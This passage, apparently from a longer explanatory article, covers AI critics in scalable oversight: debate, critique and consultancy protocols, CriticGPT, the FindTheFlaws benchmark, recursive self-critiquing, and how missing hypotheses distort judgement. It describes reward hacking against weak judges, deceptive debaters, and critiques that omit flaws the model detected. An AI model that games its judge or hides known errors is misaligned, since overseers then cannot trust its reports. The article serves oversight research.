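# Error-finding and alternative-generating critics in AI oversight

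## What a critic does in AI oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI. Many of these methods add a critic, a second AI that comments on the first one's answer to help the supervisor. An error-finding critic shows what is wrong with a given answer, while an alternative-generating critic proposes a rival answer or explanation that nobody has considered. One model can do both jobs, often under a single instruction to criticise. Whether oversight improves when the two jobs have separate prompts, rewards or models is an open question.

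### Why supervisors need help

People cannot check everything that an AI produces. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a reviewer will probably miss some of the bugs in a large program and some of the false statements in a long essay. A model trained on such a reviewer's ratings may learn to produce work that looks good but contains exactly the errors the reviewer misses. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares the AI to an expert who has access to the truth but might not report it, working under a supervisor who cannot tell a true answer from one that only seems true. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that even specialists often find AI solutions hard to verify, and that researchers have seldom asked whether a judge who rejects a wrong answer has found its real fault. This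 matters because a judge who rejects an answer for the wrong reason may well misjudge the next one.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well. For tasks that need still more help, answers may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice unless someone points them out. That criticism may also be hard to judge, and may itself be flawed.

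Oversight can take place during training, where the supervisor's verdicts shape what the model learns, or during use, where the aim is to catch a false statement or a bad action. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats these as two framings of one problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and human operators may struggle to understand and verify the result.

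In oversight with a critic, a proposer gives an answer, the critic comments on it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides whether it is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, built a system of this kind for competition-style mathematics. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, whose verdicts were also the training reward. In such a system the proposer can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a critic is one defence against it.

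### Critique, debate, consultancy and red-teaming

In critique, the simplest protocol, a model reads a question and an answer and writes a comment on a flaw, which the judge reads alongside the answer. The judge can ignore the comment, and nobody replies to it on the proposer's behalf. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to do this for summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the sample critique was that the story was set in a video game.

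In debate, the critics also answer the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AIs see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing", and the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, so the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

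They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge and returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only by computing H(q). With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)", because the adviser supplies x and the judge only has to check it. With two opposed debaters, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y)". Alice wins if she can make a statement x that survives every reply y from Bob. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

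Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until a single number remains, which the judge can test. Bob wins without stating the correct total. The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In their one experiment, two programs each claimed a digit for a handwritten image and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels chosen this way, the classifier favored the honest program's digit on 88.9 percent of images, compared with 59.4 percent accuracy from six random pixels.

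Later versions of debate often give the debaters different roles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic debate, in which the proposer writes and defends an answer and the critic agrees or disagrees.

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent argues back. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters who cannot tell true from false teach a model to sound truthful. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a user usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako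 and Goyal prefer this baseline because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not have given makes it too easy for debate to look good. In double consultancy, two AIs each argue for a different answer without seeing the other's case. The judge sees both arguments but no reply to either, so a comparison with debate can show how much of debate's value comes from the second answer and how much from the criticism.

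Red teams usually test a whole AI system rather than a single answer, feeding it hostile or unusual inputs and recording what goes wrong. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize this as a narrow version of an older practice. Military red teams also challenged the assumptions behind a plan and considered other perspectives, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model.

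### Finding an error and naming an alternative

Suppose an AI agent investigates an outage and reports that a web service failed because of a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps using more memory without releasing it. An engineer must decide whether to accept this diagnosis. One critic objects that the failures began at exactly midnight, whereas a leak builds up gradually and would reach its limit exactly then only by coincidence. Another critic suggests that the service's security certificate, which proves its identity to other machines, expired. Certificates expire at a fixed date and time, after which other machines refuse to connect. The first critic gives the engineer a reason to doubt the leak but no other cause to investigate, while the second gives her another cause to check but no evidence against the leak.

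Both moves appear in the original debate proposal. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska, and Bob names somewhere better, Bali, without finding fault with Alaska. Alice then criticises Bali, saying the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Bob's reply y in the formula above can be either kind of move, but the rules of the debate treat them differently. If Alice had dropped Alaska at her second turn and proposed Hawaii, she should have lost, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Debaters are meant to propose answers in the opening and only criticise after that. This suits training, where the penalty teaches Alice to open with her best answer, but an engineer dealing with an outage would want to hear a new suggestion even if it came late.

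Whether the two jobs differ in practice depends on the question. A closed question comes with a list of possible answers. If the list holds only "memory leak" and "expired certificate", and exactly one is right, then any argument against the leak is an argument for the certificate, and the two critics are doing the same work. Much of the debate research has this form. Michael and colleagues gave their judges two answers to each question, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, across nine tasks. When debate helps in such an experiment, the judge's score alone cannot show which job did the helping. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Kenton and colleagues call a task "closed" when no source article comes with it, and their "open debate" is one in which a debater picks its own side.)

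An open question has no such list, and the right answer may be missing from the discussion. A critic can then find errors without generating the right alternative, or generate it without finding an error. The midnight objection may rule out the leak but still leave the engineer to consider an expired certificate, a full disk, a nightly backup and causes she has not thought of. Suppose instead that the failures began at 2:37 in the afternoon, after memory use had climbed all day. The leak report now has no visible flaw, yet the certificate may have expired at 2:37. Scrutinizing the report would not reveal that, so someone has to think of the certificate as a possible cause.

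In some subjects, a critic only needs to find errors. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice alleges that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is the first mistake. The debate narrows until the judge has only one small inference to check. If that step fails, the proof fails, though the theorem may still be true, and Alice doesn't need to supply a better proof. Programs that must pass a set of tests are similar, so Elasky and colleagues had their critic evaluate the proposer's code or puzzle solution "rather than producing a competing solution".

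A diagnosis is different because the evidence rarely contradicts it outright. Midnight is an odd time for a memory leak to bring down a service, but a nightly job might have used up the last of the memory. How much the timing counts against the leak depends on whether another cause would explain it better, and probability theory can state this relation exactly. The objection therefore gets most of its force once somebody suggests the certificate as another possible cause.

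The jobs also differ in how easily a judge can check the result. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle used by Saunders and colleagues, the answer must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition on a list holds. A critique names one condition that fails, and anybody can confirm it by substituting the values. In their reading-comprehension task, the critique had to identify a wrongly answered question and also give the right answer, so the word "critique" covered both jobs. An explanation for something unknown usually offers no such quick check, although the engineer can read a certificate's expiry date in seconds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that nobody can test whether a new hypothesis is correct when it is proposed, so researchers rate its novelty and plausibility instead.

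Ratings of plausibility can favour answers that are easy to defend over accurate ones. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that must predict the next word in a document. It may pick the likeliest word from patterns it cannot explain, while another word is easier to argue for. Training by debate could then favour the second word. An alternative-generating critic has the same incentive whenever its reward depends on persuading the judge. Irving and colleagues noted that much would depend on how far the judge values "being told a better argument" over having flaws pointed out, but they did not settle the balance.

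### Three meanings of "separate"

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) supports dividing the work. It recommends that some components generate varied hypotheses and that independent ones try to reject them before any are accepted. The outage suggests a case against this division. An observer who notices the midnight timing will naturally think next of scheduled events, such as certificate expiry. A critic told only to find errors would stop one step before the answer.

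Separate critics can have different instructions, different training or different models. Different instructions are the simplest option, because a developer can run one model twice with two prompts. Instructions can also vary within error-finding. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) raises the worry that an advocate and a sceptic with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) draw their arguments from the same internal representations. The model is then likely to overlook the same things in both roles.

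Different training means that each job gets its own reward. In the mathematics system, if a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the proposer, the proposer received r and the critic 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75 and 0.25. Both roles still updated the same set of weights. A developer could instead train two separate copies, but Irving and colleagues favoured shared weights because they keep debaters evenly matched, and a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Saunders and colleagues trained answering and critique jointly so that any mistake the answering model "knows about" would also be known to the critic. Both arguments concern the gap in ability or knowledge between a proposer and a critic. An even match matters less between two critics, since neither has to refute the other.

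Different models offer the strongest separation, on the hope that they fail in different places. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined that hope with 15 models that judged the same fixed claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

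p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, they jointly accept 9.8 percent when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2 percent when it is 0.26. Cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the joint figure to 6.8 percent. In this example, improving accuracy helps more than adding variety, and measurements suggest the same. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the activations, shared mistakes rose slightly. Any benefit from pairing different models may also shrink over time, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow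 more alike as their capability rises.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test closer to a critic's daily work, though still confined to error-finding. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model, and compared reviewers. Moving the review from the original conversation to a fresh session with the same model made no significant difference. Two fresh-session reviews by that model caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, caught 56.7 percent. That pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A lightweight outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

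## How error-finding critics work and what they miss

An error-finding critic gives the judge a list of alleged flaws to check, which helps when checking a named flaw is easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticise code. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the line and objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by imagining a directory called "/safedir2". The critique also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing, so the judge has to tell the serious objection from the trivial one.

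A critic asked to find flaws will usually name some, even if the answer has none. Saunders and colleagues therefore also trained their models to estimate whether an answer contains any flaw and whether a finished critique is valid and helpful. The first estimate determines whether to ask for a critique, and the second determines whether to show it to anyone.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed. It flags 80 percent of the flawed answers and 10 percent of the sound ones.

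| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 160 of 240, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, here 160 of 200, or 80 percent. If b is the share of answers with a flaw, r the recall and f the share of sound answers that the critic wrongly flags, then

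precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Precision therefore depends on the proposer as well as the critic. If the proposer improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are flawed, the same critic raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and its precision drops to 14 percent. A judge who has learned that most alarms are false may stop reading them.

The table counts whole answers, but one can also count individual flaws. A critic that names one of three bugs in a program has caught a flawed answer but missed two of its flaws. It may also flag a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Counting flaws is harder because measuring recall requires a complete list of the real ones, which nobody has for ordinary work. Researchers often get around this by planting errors themselves.

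### Early critics of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues asked paid readers to list every criticism they had of a summary of a passage. Some readers worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from a model, with duplicates removed, and could adopt any of them with a click. Readers who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Some summaries contained a known flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden. Readers working alone found it 27 percent of the time, and readers with critiques found it 45 percent of the time. Precision hardly changed. The writers of these summaries judged 73 percent of the unaided criticisms valid and 71 percent of the aided ones.

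The task was fairly easy, since a person could check a summary in about ten minutes, yet readers who had help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the critiques left out flaws the model had detected. They chose the better of two summaries either by the model's own score for whether a summary had flaws or by how serious people found the flaw named in its critique. Choosing by the score gave better summaries, and the gap did not close as models grew. On two synthetic tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the score, so the gap depends on the task.

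McAleese and colleagues moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing programs, and from imitating human critiques to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the new critic, CriticGPT, learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs gave the contractors a definite basis for ranking, whereas on unaltered answers they often disagreed about which critique was better.

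Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time on code with natural errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The natural errors were easier to find than the inserted ones because the sample contained only errors that a human rater had already caught.

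CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. In the human-machine teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so contractors mainly improved precision. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to purely human ones 60 percent of the time, which was no better than the result for CriticGPT alone.

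Two further tests measured whether such critiques improve the final judgement. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it alleged a problem, a second rater read the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference arises because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had alleged a problem. In the other test, contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two competition programs was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had sampled many times to find programs hard enough for the test but had sampled only one critique of each.

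### Trading missed flaws against false ones

A longer list of alleged flaws is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each of CriticGPT's comments begins with a quotation from the answer, and the procedure uses this format to make the critic write more comments.

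1. The program opens a quotation in the critique, so that the model has to pick out some part of the answer and comment on it. The model writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of the two and opens another quotation, which forces a further comment. The model writes four continuations of each, eight in all.
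4. Selection and continuation repeat until there have been four rounds, which yield 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths.
5. From all 28, the program picks the one with the highest value of *reward score + λ × number of quoted passages*.

The reward score tends to fall when a critique contains invented or trivial problems, because the contractors ranked such critiques lower. The second term adds λ for every comment, true or false. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.6. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shorter critique ranks higher, but at λ = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.8, and the order reverses. In the experiments, four settings of λ produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages.

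A developer can thus adjust the balance between missed flaws and false ones without retraining the critic. Reinforcement learning alone had given CriticGPT high precision but sometimes made its critiques less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT's, and the search restored much of the thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help the judge most. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on it, which would have cost too much.

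### Detecting a flaw and identifying it

A critic can correctly judge that an answer is wrong but misidentify the error. The FindTheFlaws datasets, which Recchia and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, measure the two abilities separately. A model reads a long solution, classifies it as correct or incorrect, and identifies any error it finds. Another model then compares that error with an expert's description. One of the datasets has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts revised most of the flawed solutions to fool non-specialists. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

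| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Right error named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Of the solutions o3-mini rejected, 183 were flawed and 85 were correct. It named the right error in 118 cases, so only 44 percent of its 268 rejections would have led a judge to the actual error. Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement about which step goes wrong first. Even a model given both the correct and the flawed solution matched the experts only 73.8 percent of the time.

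The bias towards rejection did not appear on difficult medical questions, where o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both accepted every correct answer. However, o3-mini rejected 78 percent of the flawed answers, while Llama rejected 24 percent and named the right problem in only 5 percent. Scores were lowest on arguments about code that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 24 percent of these and a human expert in 26 percent, although Recchia and colleagues caution that experts often disagreed about what the fault was.

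More recent code reviewers miss very few errors on some tests, but they still reject a good deal of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six of them under three prompts. With the simplest prompt, they accepted 1.0 percent of wrong programs and rejected 10.6 percent of correct ones. False rejections rose to 14.0 percent when the prompt also asked for an explanation and to 16.0 percent with the fullest prompt, while false acceptances stayed at about one percent. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 flawed, precision would be 70 percent with the simplest prompt and 61 percent with the fullest.

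Results are less reassuring when the wrong code looks plausible. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models proposed changes to Django, a widely used web framework, including 55 that were plausible but wrong. The models accepted fewer of the wrong changes at high reasoning effort than at low. For Opus 5.5, medium effort did as well as high and cost less.

Companies that use AI code reviewers often report the share of comments that programmers "resolve", which was 73.8 percent at the appliance maker Beko. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns against reading this as precision, because a programmer can close a comment without repairing anything, and the comment may have been wrong. Better labels are hard to get. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which covers 1,600 AI reviews of 174 proposed code changes, experienced engineers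 sorted useful comments from noise and found the work complex and slow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not replace them under the stricter statistical criteria.

### Training critics and stacking them

A critic's training affects whether it tends to miss errors or to fault correct answers. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for mathematics problems. A fixed model, the actor, answers a question, the critic says whether the answer is right and gives advice, and the actor revises. Critics rewarded according to whether the revised answer was correct came to advise the actor, in most cases, to leave its answer alone. Another reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Critics trained with it fixed more errors but also spoiled more correct answers. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved for one kind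 of answer and got worse for the other, so neither reward taught it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage adds the reward for a correct revision, keeps the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2, and penalises the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 45.7 percent alone and 58.4 percent after revising with this critic's help. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for the best rival method. Both stages need problems with known answers, so the method does not directly extend to work that nobody can check.

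Some critics in the same experiments did harm. On a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, a critic trained only to imitate example critiques lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.4 to 59.5 percent. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar risk in automated searches for machine-learning models, where an AI critic comments on each attempt. A search that keeps its best result so far can tolerate a critic's random mistakes, but mistakes that consistently lean in one direction make the outcome worse. The paper advises developers to compare any run that uses a critic with one that doesn't.

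If critiques are hard to judge, another critic could review them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions. A first-level critic read two answers, then gave their own. A second-level critic also read two first-level critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for plain answers to 82.5, 90.6 and 93.8 percent at the three critique levels.

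Each level takes more work, so a fair comparison is with a vote that takes the same amount. A third-level critique takes about as much work as seven separate answers. A majority vote of seven answers scored 85.9 percent, and a vote among second-level critiques that took as much work scored 91.2 percent. The third level's lead over the critique vote was less than two of the 64 questions.

Wen and colleagues had people oversee a stronger AI on harder mathematics. The people scored 43.8 percent alone and the AI scored 63.3 percent. After reading two of the AI's answers, people scored 68.8 percent, better than either alone. They scored 70.3 percent when they also read the AI's critiques, but adding another level of criticism lowered their score to 65.6 percent. When AI models filled every role, extra levels of criticism seldom improved on the first answers.

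### Errors of omission

All these critics start from an existing answer, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. For example, a report might blame a memory leak and never mention the expired certificate that actually caused the problem. Critics notice some omissions, depending on what they can compare the answer with.

Saunders and colleagues sorted criticisms of summaries into categories, including "coverage" (the summary lacked relevant information from the passage) and "accuracy" (it stated something incorrect). Most of the model's critiques concerned coverage, and the model's help increased coverage criticisms more than any other kind. The objection that a summary should have mentioned the video game was a coverage criticism. The test could also detect the ability to find omissions, because the writers of misleading summaries planted omissions as well as false statements,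 but the 45 percent success rate combines the two.

In that task, however, the critic had read the passage containing the missing information. When Saunders and colleagues collected supporting quotations, they required one from the answer for a criticism of accuracy and one from the passage for a criticism of coverage. An engineer investigating an outage has no passage that lists the possible causes, so the critic would have to use its general knowledge to suggest the certificate as a cause and recognise that it fits.

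CriticGPT attaches its comments to the answer, but it can still report an omission if there is a relevant line of code to comment on. In one sample, a program encrypted a message and discarded the authentication tag, a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered the message. CriticGPT quoted the encryption line and objected that the program never checked the tag. McAleese and colleagues did not count such comments separately, so their results don't establish how often the critic reports omissions. They did ask raters whether a critique had missed any severe problem, which could in principle identify omissions the critic overlooked, but only if the rater noticed them first.

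Training a critic on inserted bugs favours faults with a definite location. A contractor creates each bug by editing particular lines and then describes the fault. Critiques that mention this bug tend to rank above those that don't, so the reward model learns to prefer them. A critic that instead suggests a different approach gets no credit for finding the bug, and a rater may well treat the suggestion as a trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues saw a related effect in CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They did not study bugs that spread over many lines and are hard to locate.

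A contractor could create an omission by deleting something, such as the line that checks a password. That would train the critic to notice missing parts, but only parts that the original answer contained. If the original author never considered that a certificate might have expired, the contractor has nothing to delete. To train or test for that kind of omission, a researcher needs cases where the original answer lacked the right answer and it was discovered some other way.

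FindTheFlaws has a similar limit. On its science and mathematics questions, the critic must find the first step that fails, but an argument with no failed steps may still ignore a better explanation. On its surgical questions, models argued for one of two given answers. A medical reviewer noticed that for two of these questions the best answer was not among the options. Recchia and colleagues labelled both questions "inferior" so that other researchers could exclude them. Excluding them makes sense for a test of error-finding, but it removes the cases in which a critic would have to name a missing alternative.

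Knowing the alternative may not make a critic better at finding the error, either. In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 could sometimes recall the fix the real developers had adopted. *More Effort or a Different Model?* reports that, at every level of effort, the model accepted wrong changes more often on the issues where it fully recalled the fix.

The recursive experiments come closest to measuring how often a critic reaches an answer it was not given. Each AI critic read two candidate answers and then gave its own. When one candidate was right, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 55.5 percent of the time and Gemma2 9B 42.3 percent. When both were wrong, Qwen gave the right answer 1.1 percent of the time and Gemma 13.6 percent. Adding two more levels of criticism did not help, leaving Qwen at 1.3 percent and lowering Gemma to 2.7 percent. These are small, older models, and Wen and colleagues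 selected questions that the models usually got wrong, so a stronger critic should do better.

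## How a critic can propose hypotheses nobody has considered

A judge who weighs every piece of evidence correctly can still become confident in a wrong answer if nobody proposes the right one. An alternative-generating critic is meant to prevent this. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how much harm a missing hypothesis does and when it does almost none.

### The arithmetic of a missing hypothesis

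Suppose the web service that failed at midnight has three possible causes: a memory leak, a traffic spike (a sudden rush of visitors) and an expired certificate. Past outages give these causes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before anyone looks at the time of the failure. These are the priors. Each cause also has a likelihood, the probability that the failures would begin at midnight if that cause were the real one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1:

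P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / sum of the same product over all causes considered.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a midnight start | Result with two causes considered | Result with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Traffic spike | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Expired certificate | 0.2 | 0.9 | not considered | 0.73 |

An engineer who has considered only the leak and the traffic spike splits all the probability between them, giving the leak 0.625. An error-finding critic then tells her that a leak doesn't explain the midnight start well. She uses the correct likelihood of 0.1 and makes no arithmetic mistake, but her confidence in the leak rises to 0.77 because a traffic spike explains the midnight start even worse. When somebody mentions the certificate, her confidence in the leak falls to 0.20.

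If the missing cause has probability m given the evidence, every probability on the shorter list should be multiplied by 1 − m. Here m is 0.73, so the engineer's figure for the leak was nearly four times too high. When m is small, the omission hardly matters. Suppose the failures had instead begun in mid-afternoon after memory use had climbed all day, and the likelihoods under the three causes were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Considering only two causes, the engineer would again put the leak at 0.77, but adding the certificate would lower that only to 0.73. Her confidence is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to judge whether she has missed a cause.

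She could check how well her causes explain the evidence. If she considers only the leak and the spike, a midnight start has a probability of 0.08. That is a weak warning, since any exact time is improbable under most causes. She could also set aside a probability of 0.2 for "something else", but then she needs the likelihood of a midnight start under a cause she can't describe. If she guesses 0.1, the leak is still the most probable cause, at 0.59. Most of the critic's value comes from naming the certificate, which replaces that guess with a likelihood of 0.9.

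### What people miss in a list

People underestimate how often a problem has a cause that isn't on their list, even when they are told the list is probably incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a chart that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that won't start. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The full chart had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw charts with three of the named branches removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

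The last column below, calculated from the full-chart answers, shows what students would have said if the removed branches did not exist and they had rescaled the rest to add up to 100.

| Branch | Full chart (93 students) | Three branches removed (29 students) | Full-chart answers rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
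| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39.0 | not shown | not shown |

Students who saw the shorter chart should have put 46.8 failures under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see, much as the engineer did with her two causes. The third group, which did not see the battery, fuel and engine branches, did somewhat better, putting 22.7 there when the right number was 61.1. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience put 21.5 there, when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1. The groups were small (16 mechanics saw the shorter chart), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

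*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* seems to point the other way. It reports that medical professionals and students overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not when they reasoned from effect to cause. Diagnosing an outage is reasoning from effect to cause, but so is explaining why a car won't start, and people did that badly. Perhaps people making a diagnosis do weigh the alternatives that come to mind, and their main mistake is not noticing that a list has left some out.

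### Considering another outcome

Prompting people to consider another possibility reduces several kinds of bias. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people read new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite corrected their judgements more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

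An outage has many possible causes and no single opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering other alternatives works as well as considering the opposite. They relied on the known effect that people who write an explanation of how something might happen come to think it more likely. In one experiment, 307 students read files about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. The files showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Students who explained why risk-takers would do better estimated a correlation of 0.65, and those who explained why they would do worse estimated −0.17. Students who explained two different relationships, one after the other, gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they explained.

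That matches the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing, but the true figure was zero. The second explanation undid the effect of arguing for one answer but left the students' shared preconception in place. The same exercise may help a judge who has just read a proposer's case, but there is no reason to expect it to correct a mistake the judge already had.

In another experiment, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball followers to estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. Some first explained how the Expos might win, and some of those then explained how another team might win.

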